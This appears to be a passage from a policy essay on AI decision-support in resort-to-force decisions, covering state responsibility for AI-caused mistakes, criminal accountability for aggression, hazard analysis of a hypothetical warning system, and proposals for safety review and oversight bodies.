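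Good performance in targeting also does not carry over to decisions about whether to use force. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. His argument is about what bombing can achieve, so more accurate targeting would not refute it.

Speed is also usually more important in targeting than in deciding whether to go to war, because a target may move within minutes. Unless it is responding to a missile warning, a government often has days or weeks to decide, and can use them to find a second source or talk to the other side. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* recommends that analysts know when to question a machine's recommendations. Leaders deciding on war should often find this easier than targeting staff do, provided that they don't adopt the pace of a targeting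 system unnecessarily.

The Chinese ship incident during the same war is closer to a resort-to-force decision than anything Maven is known to have done. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, the analyst used AI twice, first to interpret the intelligence about the cargo and then to write the result up as a standard intelligence report. Because the report was in the familiar format, the officers who received it had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its mistaken central claim. A note at the top saying so would have taken almost no effort to add and would have shown them what to check before they sent aircraft.

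## Three accidents and the responsibility of states

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, China could have held the United States responsible without knowing which analyst had trusted the chatbot. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. An injured state may claim reparation and may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer comply. It is less clear whether an honest mistake breaks the rule against using force, and governments have said very little about mistakes involving AI.

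Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, works through the problem with three imagined accidents. In each, states have deployed armed underwater vehicles that can fire in self-defence without a human order.

- Flawed system: State A's vehicles misidentify two of State B's warships, which are passing lawfully through A's territorial sea, as an imminent threat and sink them. A had tested the vehicles under realistic conditions.
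- Poisoned system: State B corrupts the data on which A trains its vehicles, or hacks the vehicles later. They then fire at a cruise ship and a naval operations centre, both belonging to State C.
- Competing systems: A's vehicles approach B's and use sonar to study them, and B's vehicles jam the sonar. A's vehicles respond to jamming with warning shots, and B's respond to the shots by sinking A's vehicles.

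These are cases of automated self-defence, but Deeks thinks her analysis of the flawed system would presumably also apply if the software had only advised people to fire.

### The rule, the standard of care and the excuse

A lawyer has to establish which rule a state may have broken, how much care the rule required and whether the state has an excuse. The rule here is the UN Charter's ban on using force. The Security Council had not authorised any of these attacks and the victims had not consented, so only self-defence could justify them.

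The standard of care determines whether a mistake about self-defence breaks the rule. If the law tolerates reasonable mistakes and the state made one, it did nothing wrongful. Otherwise, it acted wrongfully unless it has an excuse. The most relevant excuse is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to obey the rule. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a standard example. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that deploys AI knowing that it can fail has arguably accepted the risk of errors.

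International humanitarian law applies separately from the ban on force. B's warships would be lawful targets in a war, so sinking them could break the ban without breaking humanitarian law. The cruise ship is civilian, so attacking it could break both. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks humanitarian law. Some argue it does not, because states often compensate victims without admitting liability. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that states also pay this way after obvious violations, so a payment does not show whether an attack was lawful. The same is true of the American payment for Flight 655.

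### Three standards of care

Under strict liability, a state that attacks by mistake is responsible however careful it was. The UN Charter's wording gives this some support, because it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a government reasonably believes that one has occurred. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) proposed this standard after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Strict liability would protect victims, who could not have prevented the error. It would also encourage testing, since a state with fewer accidents would owe less. But a careful state would be as responsible for an accident as a reckless one.

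Another possibility is to accept mistakes that are honest and objectively reasonable. Several governments' sympathy for the United States in 1988 supports this standard. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts it, but only for on-the-spot reactions with no time for deliberation. Deeks uses good faith and objective reasonableness as her baseline for AI. In her view, a reasonable state would train its system on enough good data, test it thoroughly and review whether it could comply with humanitarian law. After an accident, the state should have to prove it had done so.

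Deeks says that before deploying a system, a state should also demand very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers attack it and run it against a rival system. She argues that a reasonable state would do all this anyway. If governments disagreed, she would have them adopt a higher standard she calls "abundance of caution".

The table shows how the result depends on the standard. Deeks applies strict liability only to the flawed system, and the other two results in the strict liability column extend her reasoning.

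| Accident | Strict liability | Honest and reasonable mistake | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | A is responsible | A is not responsible if it proves that it built and tested the vehicles with reasonable care | A is probably responsible, because the extra checks should have exposed the fault |
| Poisoned system | A is responsible unless force majeure excuses it | A is probably responsible if B corrupted the data before A's tests, but may not be if B acted later and A's security was reasonable | A is probably responsible unless its security was very strong and B's skill was unforeseeable |
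| Competing systems | B is probably responsible for sinking A's vehicles | Both states acted unreasonably, because they should have expected such an encounter | The case against both is stronger, because neither tested its vehicles against a rival system |

Deeks may be too confident that more testing would have exposed the flawed system. Tests cannot cover every situation at sea, and after an accident it is easy to assume that somebody was careless. Even a very accurate system can cause accidents if a state uses it often enough. If the vehicles correctly hold fire in 99.9% of encounters with harmless ships, and have 1,000 such encounters a year, the chance of at least one wrongful attack that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The state could hardly say that it did not expect any wrongful attack, even if it did not expect one on any particular ship.

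In the poisoning case, the timing of B's interference matters because A's own tests might have revealed the corrupted data. If B interfered later, A could claim force majeure, though C could reply that hacking is a known risk of autonomous weapons. C might also be tempted to strike back. Deeks thinks A should contact C immediately and perhaps share technical evidence of the tampering, because C has no need to defend itself if the attack was an accident. B may be responsible too. Few lawyers would say that hacking a weapon is itself a use of force. But if B could foresee that the vehicles would fire at someone, C has a stronger argument that B caused an unlawful use of force.

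Deeks thinks the clash between the two fleets might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when such encounters were very rare, but that states should now expect them. However, it is not obvious what A did wrong. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force. If other states agree, A was careless but may not have broken the ban on force, and carelessness alone does not make a state responsible.

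### Does the ban on force depend on intent?

Most writers on the subject hold that a state breaks the ban on the use of force only if it intends to use force. Buchan distinguishes three things they could mean. Suppose State A fires a missile at a military base in State B.

- Specific intent: A must hit the target it meant to hit. If the missile hits a village in B instead, A has not broken the ban.
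- Hostile intent: A must mean to use force against the state it hits. Hitting the village breaks the ban, but hitting State C by mistake does not.
- General intent: A must mean to use force against somebody. Hitting C now breaks the ban too, but a missile that launches because of a technical fault does not.

Buchan rejects all three. He argues that a state can break the ban without intending to use force and without being negligent.

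Writers who favour a hostile-intent requirement often cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. An American aircraft hit the embassy by mistake during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing several Chinese nationals. The embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but a CIA map still showed the wrong location after reviews in 1997 and 1998. China protested at a "gross violation of Chinese sovereignty" but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. These writers infer that China did not think the ban applied, because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia.

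Buchan reads the Security Council debate differently. China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and that NATO must take responsibility "[w]hether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. These governments may have relied on general intent, or on the negligent failure to correct the map, but Buchan finds it more convincing that they held the United States responsible regardless of fault.

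His reading fits China's words but is weak evidence of a legal rule, since none of the three governments cited the ban on force. The Security Council had not authorised NATO's campaign, so a critic could have called any bombing in it a violation of the Charter, even one that hit its intended target.

Recent statements about cyber operations support Buchan better. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union uses a similar test. He found no government statement that made intent or negligence a condition. But these governments were explaining when a cyber operation counts as force, not what happens when a state wrongly believes it is defending itself.

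Buchan also makes the practical argument that victims can seldom prove what another state intended or whether it was negligent. He uses causation to limit responsibility. A state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state would have expected. For example, a state is responsible if its surveillance drone crashes into a foreign village during a storm that forecasters had predicted, but not if freak weather brings the drone down.

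Under this test, taking every reasonable precaution does not clear a state if the harm was still foreseeable. Buchan gives the example of a state that plants a virus in a nuclear facility's isolated network. If a technician accidentally releases the virus onto the internet, the state is responsible for damage in other countries even if it tried to contain the virus, because it should have known the virus might escape.

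In practice, Buchan would examine much of the same evidence as Deeks. He would not hold a state responsible for a hacked system if the state had tested the system comprehensively and the system had resisted earlier tampering, because the hack would then be unforeseeable. The two approaches differ most when a state knows of a risk, does everything reasonable to reduce it and goes ahead anyway. The fleet with a 63% chance of a wrongful attack could be such a case. Its owner would probably be responsible under Buchan's test but might not be under a standard of reasonable mistake.

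### When a leader gives the order

With a decision-support system, a person decides to use force. In the example of the launchers on trains, the leader who orders a strike on the rail junction means to hit that target in that country, so all three kinds of intent are present. Causation is also easy to show. Intent would become an issue again only if the strike hit something else, as in Belgrade.

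The dispute is then about the leader's mistaken belief that the neighbour was about to attack. Buchan's argument that the ban on force applies regardless of fault does not settle it, because self-defence is an exception to the ban. A lawyer could agree with him about the ban and still accept a reasonable mistake as grounds for claiming self-defence. The court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool.

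The International Court of Justice has given some support to those who would reject such mistakes as a defence. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites that judgment in noting that mistaken uses of force may be unlawful. But the court was not considering a false warning, and a state could argue that an objective test should still depend on what it could have known at the time.

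Milanovic's exception would not cover a leader who had days to decide. Force majeure would not help much either, because a false warning does not make it materially impossible to hold fire.

Even a correct warning would not make force necessary if a peaceful alternative was reasonably available. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, argues that a system reporting a 90% likelihood of attack should at least give the grounds for that figure. He also opposes using long-range predictions to justify early strikes. If software predicts an attack in six months, the government has time to try diplomacy.

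AI could also raise the standard of care. As Roscini points out, a state has to judge necessity using all the information reasonably available, and AI can make more information available. Suppose a government's system could have compared the trains with those in the neighbour's earlier exercises, but nobody asked it to. The government might then look more careless than one that had no such system.

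A person can check the software's advice and still be wrong. In an example from Pacholska, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards a military base at night. The base's defence system identifies them as a possible threat. The commander uses lights and audio warnings, which the villagers do not heed, then asks human sentries to look. The sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises an attack. Pacholska argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility in such cases, because the difficulty comes from the unsettled law on honest mistakes. That is also largely true of decisions to go to war, although AI makes it harder to establish whether a mistake was reasonable.

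### Test records and calibrated trust as proof

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, says self-defence should be judged by the information available at the time. A government would therefore need evidence from before the strike that it had good reason to rely on its system. Later tests would not show what it had reason to believe when it acted.

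As with the wargame tests, the records would have to cover the system officials used and show what they did about its known faults. If tests had shown that the system could count one event twice, the government should be able to produce an instruction telling officials to check whether separate alerts had a common source.

It would also need evidence about the people using the system. Suppose governments X and Y use the same system, and each runs 40 exercises, 20 with correct warnings and 20 with false ones. Officials in X challenge 16 of the false warnings and 3 of the correct ones, while those in Y challenge 2 of each. Both governments could produce the same test results for the software, but only X could show that its officials usually recognised a false warning. X's results would be good evidence of calibrated trust, at least in situations like those in the exercises.

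The state that suffered the attack would rarely have access to these records. Cen (2026) describes a similar problem in domestic disputes, where people challenging AI systems often cannot get evidence because access, expertise and resources are unevenly distributed. In a dispute between states, the evidence could also be a military secret. These obstacles are a good reason to make the attacking state prove that its mistake was reasonable, as Deeks proposes. A government that had kept no records, or refused to release them, would then probably lose the dispute, so it would have less to gain from avoiding tests. But international law has no uniform approach to the burden of proof, and a court might not adopt Deeks's proposal.

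### Prosecuting a leader for aggression

An individual who starts an unlawful war may commit the crime of aggression under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). The crime covers planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression. It applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, and only if the character, gravity and scale of the act make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. An analyst who passed on a false warning or an engineer who trained the model would almost certainly not meet this definition.

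A prosecutor would also have to prove that the leader knew the facts that made the use of force unlawful. Article 32 of the Statute (in the University of Nottingham's *Mistake of fact*) excuses a mistake of fact only if it negates the mental element of the crime. A leader who sincerely but carelessly believed a false warning might have this defence. The state could then be responsible for an unreasonable mistake even though its leader was not guilty of aggression. The defence would be much weaker if messages showed that the leader knew the warning was unreliable, or had asked staff to adjust the system until it supported a war.

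Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that some commentators have advocated strict liability for such crimes. Applying strict liability to aggression would mean changing the definition of the crime, because the current definition depends on what the leader knew.

The ICC's jurisdiction over aggression, which began in July 2018, is also narrow. The court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member state's nationals or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the court could not try anyone for aggression over the 2026 war without a referral, which the United States could veto. Member states can opt out, and in 2017 they decided that the court should not try nationals of members that had not ratified the amendments on aggression. Partly because of such limits, Ukraine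 and the Council of Europe agreed in 2025 to create a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine.

### Accountability when records are missing

Even a court with jurisdiction might find no record of how an AI system had contributed to a decision. Sarah Logan, an international relations scholar, argues that courts can still hold people accountable. In a paper summarised in ANU's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, she notes that AI does not produce the documents governments normally rely on for accountability. She suggests learning from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which operated from 1993 to 2017. Its judges had to decide who was responsible for war crimes using incomplete records and technical evidence they were not trained to interpret.

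Logan draws three practices from the tribunal's cases:

- Corroboration: In the *Krstić* case, survivors described mass executions. Shell casings, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts.
- Contestability: In *Popović*, defence experts attacked the methods used to identify victims from DNA. The judges concluded that the challenge had only strengthened the evidence.
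- Authentication: In *Tolimir*, the judges accepted American satellite images as authentic because of their source, although the United States would not let the court discuss how it had produced them.

An inquiry could use these practices to investigate the strike on the rail junction without explaining every number inside the models. Investigators could compare satellite images and system logs to establish that both alerts came from the same trains. Rival experts could rerun the saved system with one alert removed and debate the result. Officials could testify about what they had checked. This evidence might be enough to show that the system had counted one event twice and that nobody had asked about it.

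The comparison with DNA is imperfect because scientists can test DNA methods on people whose identities they already know, but there are few past crises on which to test a forecast of war. Authentication is also less useful for forecasts. It can help show that a photographed mass grave existed, but for a warning it mainly shows what the leader read. A court that accepted a secret system's forecast because it trusted the government that produced it would be assuming the reliability that the government needed to prove. Corroborating evidence and the chance to contest the forecast would be better safeguards.

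Governments can also prevent some of the gaps that concern Logan. They may be unable to record a model's reasons as they would record a cabinet discussion, but they can save the model version, its inputs and outputs, and the questions that officials asked. Her proposal would be most useful when a government had failed to keep these records. Somebody would still need the authority to collect the evidence. The Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal, but any permanent member could veto a similar court for its own leaders.

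## Proposals for safety review and an oversight body

Assaad and Williams want governments to look for dangers before they install an AI system that advises leaders on war, and for as long as they use it. Courts and inquiries usually examine a warning system only after it has contributed to a disaster or a near miss. Assaad and Williams's colleagues in an Australian research project have proposed people and institutions that could carry out these safety reviews. Erskine (2025) collected many of the proposals in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* after Australian officials had commented on them.

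### Four recommendations

Assaad and Williams recommend that:

- Trained experts carry out a safety review before a government adopts the system. They can advise against using it. If they approve it, they should also list the events that would trigger a new review.
- The review cover security, trust and liability as well as the technology.
- The government document what the software does and what the people around it are responsible for, and train those people.
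- States consider setting up an independent regulator to check the reviews and make sure that officials act on them. Nuclear regulation could offer some ideas.

The option of advising against the system improves on the version in Erskine's report, which mentioned only assessing and reducing the risks. If a review can end only in approval, officials have little reason to ask whether they need the system at all.

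Assaad and Williams do not list what should trigger a review, but the earlier cases suggest several triggers. The supplier may change the model, an integrator may connect a new source of data, or staff may start using the system for a purpose nobody has tested. A false alarm should also trigger a review, even if officers catch it in time.

They also do not specify how the experts should conduct the review. Since they take their definition of safety from Leveson, her method of hazard analysis is a natural choice.

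### A hazard analysis of the warning system

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts look for dangerous instructions and information passing between parts that all work, as well as for the broken parts that many older methods start from. They count people and organisations as parts. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control structure, which shows how the parts influence one another. Next they ask when each control action, meaning each way one part influences another, would be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

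Suppose reviewers apply this to the hypothetical warning system, which counted one set of trains twice and told the leader that an attack was 80% likely. They might name three losses:

- The state uses force against a neighbour that was not about to attack.
- The neighbour attacks, and the government has had no usable warning.
- The government cannot show afterwards why it acted, so nobody can correct the fault or answer for it.

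The main hazard is that a leader misunderstands what a neighbouring state is doing. Listing missed attacks as a hazard too prevents reviewers from making the system appear safe by having it issue almost no warnings. Listing missing explanations makes designers address liability, rather than leaving it to lawyers after a war.

The table shows a simple control structure. Each controller needs information about the results of its actions, which engineers call feedback.

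| Controller | What it does | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves, restricts or suspends the system | Test results, false alarms, notice of changes |
| Developer | Trains and updates the models | Errors that users find in service |
| Integrator | Connects the models to data sources and sets up the display | Users' problems, notice of changes to models or data |
| Software and duty analysts | Present a threat level | Sensor data, with the source and age of each item |
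| Leader | Orders force, waits or negotiates | The threat level, independent advice, messages from the neighbour |

Drawing the structure can expose problems before anyone tests the software. For example, it can reveal that the developer might never learn about errors made in a crisis because the government keeps them secret, or that the supplier could update a model without telling the integrator.

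Reviewers would then examine each action in turn. Presenting a threat level counts as a control action because it influences what the leader does. It can be unsafe in any of the four ways that STPA analysts check for every action.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not present a level when the leader needs one | The neighbour prepares an attack in a way the models have never seen. The screen stays blank, and the leader assumes that all is calm | A missed attack |
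| The system presents a level when doing so is dangerous | The screen shows 80% because the software has counted the same trains twice | Unnecessary force |
| The level arrives too early, too late or in the wrong order | The leader sees a plan to strike the rail junction before analysts have checked the threat level | Unnecessary force |
| The level stays on screen too long or disappears too soon | The 80% remains overnight after the launchers have gone home, or vanishes because a sensor has failed | Unnecessary force or a missed attack |

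A design review can easily overlook a warning that disappears too soon, like the stall warning on Air France Flight 447.

The last step is to look for causes. The obvious technical cause of the false 80% is that the software cannot recognise when two alerts describe one event. An adversary could also produce the false figure deliberately by planting videos of trains, perhaps to make the government distrust later alarms. The leader might accept the figure too readily after hundreds of quiet days on which the system was right. The supplier and the ministry may each have assumed that the other was checking for duplicates.

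The best argument for the broad review that Assaad and Williams recommend is that these causes span technology, security, trust and liability, which separate departments would normally handle. A security team, for example, might protect the network perfectly without asking whether anyone could fool the models with public videos.

### From hazards to requirements

The unsafe actions lead to requirements that somebody can check. For the software, they might be:

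- When the data are unlike anything in training, or a sensor fails, the screen shows "unable to assess" instead of going blank.
- The software groups alerts that may describe the same event and shows the threat level with the group counted once. In the example, the leader would have seen 17% beside the 80%.
- Every threat level shows the age of the data behind it and expires unless new data support it.
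- The system withholds plans for using force until an analyst has confirmed the threat level.

The requirements should also cover staff. At least one analyst should estimate the threat before seeing the software's figure. Before the leader orders a strike, a named official should contact the neighbour or record why that was impossible. Staff should also practise with a mix of true and false warnings.

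The records should show when each item appeared on the screen and who approved the alert threshold, as well as the model version, its inputs and outputs, and officials' questions.

Some of these requirements conflict with the need to warn of an attack. Withholding plans until an analyst has checked the threat level makes sense when the government has days to decide, but it could be disastrous if missiles will land in ten minutes. The designers would need to add an exception for that case and then do a second analysis of how the exception could go wrong, because a hurried official might use it to avoid the check.

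STPA does not show how likely an accident is, and it can miss causes that no reviewer thinks of. The "unable to assess" requirement can also be hard to meet, because software may fail to recognise that its data are unfamiliar. However, reviewers can recognise that a blank screen may mislead a leader even if they do not understand every number inside the model.

### Experts, integrators and people who object

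The sociologist Jenny Davis proposes "experts-in-the-loop". In Erskine's summary, she wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to be central to decisions about war, and to have enough technical training to understand what AI can and cannot do. She would prohibit automated decisions to use force. She also thinks it is not enough to rely on technicians who understand the software but not the adversary. In the example, an expert on the neighbour's army might recognise the trains as part of a yearly exercise, which a software engineer would probably not know about.

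The West Point experiments partly support Davis, because the cadets accepted wrong AI advice less often than the public did. But the Vincennes crew were also trained, and they still misjudged an airliner. Expertise helps most when experts have time to use it and do not all depend on the same source.

Müller and colleagues focus on integrators, who must understand both the developers' technology and the users' decisions. Their clearest example of what happens without integrators does not involve AI. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a Signal group chat that accidentally included a journalist, because an automatic contact suggestion had saved his number under an official's name. The encryption worked, but nobody had asked whether an ordinary phone with automatic contact updates was suitable for planning an attack.

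Müller and colleagues set out ten "pillars" for integrators, running from the first decision to adopt a system to emergency plans for its failure. They apply these to a government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model for advice on war. The integrator's first job is to ask whether anyone can do this responsibly, and whether the existing way of deciding is better. If the project goes ahead, the integrator would investigate the training data as far as possible, log all of the model's inputs and outputs, watch for updates, and arrange a way to shut the model down centrally. Müller and colleagues also suggest that the government have a policy for compensating the victims of an unwarranted attack.

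Integrators must also consider what users will tolerate. When the US military tried a planning aid in 2003, users kept looking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible methods it offered. Müller and colleagues warn that if the approved system is too restrictive, a powerful user may bypass it and use a public chatbot instead. The government would then have no record of the advice its leader followed, however well it had documented the approved system.

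Integrators may lack the authority to prevent this, because a minister can overrule them and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues recommend better contracts, compulsory training and structured discussions between integrators and users. These would help, but integrators who expect to lose their jobs for objecting also need someone to turn to outside the minister's office.

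Yee-Kuang Heng, of the University of Tokyo, is more concerned with groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning a shared view. He would train analysts to imagine several possible futures and create a "challenge function", meaning staff whose job is to question AI-assisted analysis. He wants governments to make this routine in normal times. Officials who have never questioned the software are unlikely to start when a leader needs an answer in a crisis.

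The run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why governments need such challenges and how they can go wrong. An official British inquiry later criticised the flawed intelligence behind the case for war, and the Ministry of Defence responded with a handbook that encouraged staff to question plans. In Washington, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith had presented itself as a healthy challenge to the CIA, but critics accused it of producing intelligence that supported an invasion. A challenge team should therefore have to test both the case for war and the case for waiting. Otherwise, a leader could set one up to attack whichever analysis was inconvenient.

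### A minimum standard and proxy responsibility

Good staff may leave, and a new government may ignore their habits. Osoba, who has worked at LinkedIn and the research organisation RAND, proposes a minimal standard for governing military AI, adapted from practice in private companies. He doubts that technical explanations of opaque models will solve the accountability problem, but argues that even a short standard could encourage a culture of accountability. Such a standard could, for example, require a ministry to list every AI tool it uses and name an official responsible for each. The list might have revealed that an analyst was using a chatbot to interpret intelligence about the Chinese ship.

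A minimal standard is easier to adopt than a full safety review, and officials are more likely to follow it. But they may treat the minimum as sufficient. For example, officials could not have learned from a complete list of tools that the warning system could count one event twice.

Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* addresses the problem that so many people contribute to an AI system's output that nobody seems responsible for it. "Proxy responsibility" means that an actor accepts responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of a machine, that cannot bear responsibility itself. A rough comparison is a vet who can be held responsible for certifying that a horse is fit to race.

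Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body and argues that it would create the conditions for holding individuals responsible. According to Erskine's report, the body would be part of the military's organisation, have strong links to politics, the law and industry, and advise those considering the use of force. Its members would include developers, integrators, decision-makers, people from civil society, and specialists in law, ethics and technology.

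Sienknecht's experts would be closer to the decision than the regulator that Assaad and Williams suggest, close enough to explain how much weight to give the software's advice. The regulator could judge the system without having earlier advice to defend. A government could have both. If it can set up only one, the regulator should probably come first, because advice during a crisis cannot make up for installing a system that should not have been approved.

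### What the existing rules cover

Governments have written many principles and some rules for military AI, but few deal clearly with advice on whether to start a war. The main texts are the British directive JSP 936 on dependable AI in defence, a US directive on autonomy in weapons, US guidance on nuclear planning, a US-led Political Declaration, a "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239.

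| Text | Status | Does it cover software that advises on starting a war? |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, 2024 | Directive within the UK Ministry of Defence | Possibly when the ministry uses the software, but not when the prime minister's own staff do |
| Directive on autonomy in weapons, 2023 | US Defense Department policy | No, it concerns weapons |
| Nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | US Defense Department policy | Yes, but only for decisions about nuclear weapons |
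| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding; 51 states had signed by that November | Only through general principles |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Not binding; 61 states supported it | Partly, and most clearly for nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Request for views | It includes the subject but sets no rules |

The American nuclear guidance requires a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the requirement covers warnings and advice as well as the final decision. Erskine and Miller note that the REAIM Blueprint uses similar language. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to maintain human control, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on it in 2024.

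These promises rule out the worst form of automation but do little to ensure the quality of human control. NORAD had people in the loop in 1979, but they had to work out for themselves that the attack on their screens came from a test. A duty officer who approves every warning in three seconds also counts as being in the loop, though that leaves little time for judgment. None of the promises covers conventional war, which might lead to a nuclear one.

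Erskine and Miller argue that the Political Declaration treats military AI almost entirely as a weapons issue, and refers to humanitarian law instead of the law on resorting to force. This criticism may be a little harsh, because the Declaration's definition of AI includes software that makes predictions and recommendations. But a government could follow every principle in it without considering how AI might influence a decision to go to war. The Blueprint comes closer to addressing that decision, since it mentions intelligence, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and the UN Charter. Müller and colleagues still object that neither text distinguishes starting a war from fighting one, and that both describe good outcomes without explaining how to achieve them.

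In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Erskine submitted the Australian project's recommendations, and the Secretary-General published a report on the responses in June 2025. Diplomats have continued to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in a separate forum, where 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for clear human responsibility.

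JSP 936 is closer to everyday practice than the international texts, and Müller and colleagues see it as a promising early step towards recognising integrators. They also quote a critic who calls it "a doctrine of process, not prohibition". A process can still be useful if it can end in refusal. But a defence ministry's directive does not bind the prime minister's office, where the decision to go to war may be made.

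US policy has a similar gap. The directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to a chatbot that summarises intelligence for the president. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy covers decision support for campaign planning, but it promotes adoption rather than restricting use.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions might help, because it requires member states to check whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. Müller and colleagues say this requirement arguably applies to AI systems that advise on resorting to force. The argument is stronger for a model that plans strikes than for one that only warns of an attack, because a government could describe a warning model as an intelligence tool. The United States is not a party to the protocol.

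Erskine and Miller offer several explanations for the gap. Advisory software looks harmless because it does not fire weapons, and companies sell much the same software to civilians. Deliberations about war are secret, and governments guard their right to conduct them. Direct use remains largely a forecast, so the issue is easy to postpone.

Procurement may be a quicker route to safety review than a treaty, because a government can insist on contract terms without waiting for other states to agree. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that existing legal duties and policy commitments already imply that buyers should ask why they need an AI system, keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for the purchase. SIPRI also finds it difficult to tell how far states do this. In Erskine's report, Deeks proposes contract terms that would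 let the defence department see a system's training data and known limits.

### Secrecy and speed

Leaders are unlikely to let outsiders watch them decide whether to go to war, but a reviewer mainly needs access to the system, its tests and its records, which a government can provide in peacetime to people with security clearance. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has already done something similar, reporting on how the country's intelligence agencies use AI. The review found that many agencies had boards to govern AI use and knew about the risk of biased data. Sarah Logan, writing in Erskine's report, wants the agencies to discuss accuracy just as openly among themselves.

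Secret oversight is harder for the public to trust. A government could at least disclose who carried out the review and whether it accepted the reviewers' findings. It should keep the alert thresholds secret, because an adversary who knew them could prepare an attack that stayed below them.

Speed is a more serious problem. Osoba imagines a state whose slow AI governance delays its decisions enough to weaken deterrence. An adversary might attack if it expected to achieve its aims before the state could respond. However, most of a safety review would happen long before a crisis. Only a few checks would remain during one, such as asking whether two alerts have the same source, which might take a minute.

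A crisis may itself trigger a new review, because the system is suddenly facing data unlike any in its training, and nobody could complete a full review that day. The government should decide in advance how the system will work in such conditions. The system might continue to show individual alerts but stop producing a combined threat level or plans for a strike. The leader would lose some help at a bad moment, but would be less likely to rely on a threat level that nobody had reason to trust.

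Neil Renic, who worries about the effect of AI on moral judgement, goes further and defends some inefficiency. A process with no spare time works only while events match the plan, and people need slack to notice that a crisis is different and to improvise. This argument is more convincing when a government is considering an invasion over several weeks than when it is responding to a missile warning.

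### Capture and blame

An oversight body can also come to serve the people it is supposed to check. Few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance the work requires, and many of them will have worked for a supplier or hope to. Sienknecht's proposal increases this risk by including developers and decision-makers as members. Their knowledge is useful, but they should not vote on whether to approve a system they built or want to use.

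A regulator's independence also depends on money, as NORAD's failed request for a separate test computer shows. A regulator with its own budget and testers would not have to request resources from the organisation it was checking. Fixed terms would make its members harder to dismiss, and a right to report to a legislative committee would make it harder to suppress their objections. A determined leader could still appoint loyal members, but these measures would make the appointments more visible.

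The body could also be blamed for decisions it cannot control. If it only gives advice, a leader can ignore its warning about the software, start a war by mistake and then ask why the experts did not object more strongly. A leader who follows the advice can use the experts' approval as an excuse. In either case, proxy responsibility would turn into the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

The oversight body's responsibility should match its authority. It should have the power to stop a government from installing or updating a system, and it should be responsible for the systems and updates it approves. It should not have a veto over going to war, because that is a decision for elected leaders. A leader who used a system against the body's advice would have to give written reasons. Under Walker-Munro and Assaad's principle, the body's responsibility would not reduce the leader's.

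### Can anyone test for safety this broad?

Leveson defines safety as freedom from any undesirable outcome, but almost every decision about war has undesirable outcomes. Assaad and Williams accept that people will disagree about what counts as harm and that the answer can change with circumstances. A sceptic could reasonably object that a regulator cannot test for something so broad, and that officials could use the definition to approve or reject whatever they liked.

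The definition is too broad to be a test, but reviewers can use it to choose the losses and test the requirements that follow from them. Suppose they stage 60 events that appear in both the sensor data and the news, and the software groups the reports correctly every time. A system that failed on 1 in 20 such events would pass all 60 tests only about 5% of the time (0.95^60). The reviewers could be fairly confident that the real failure rate was below 1 in 20, at least for events like the ones they staged.

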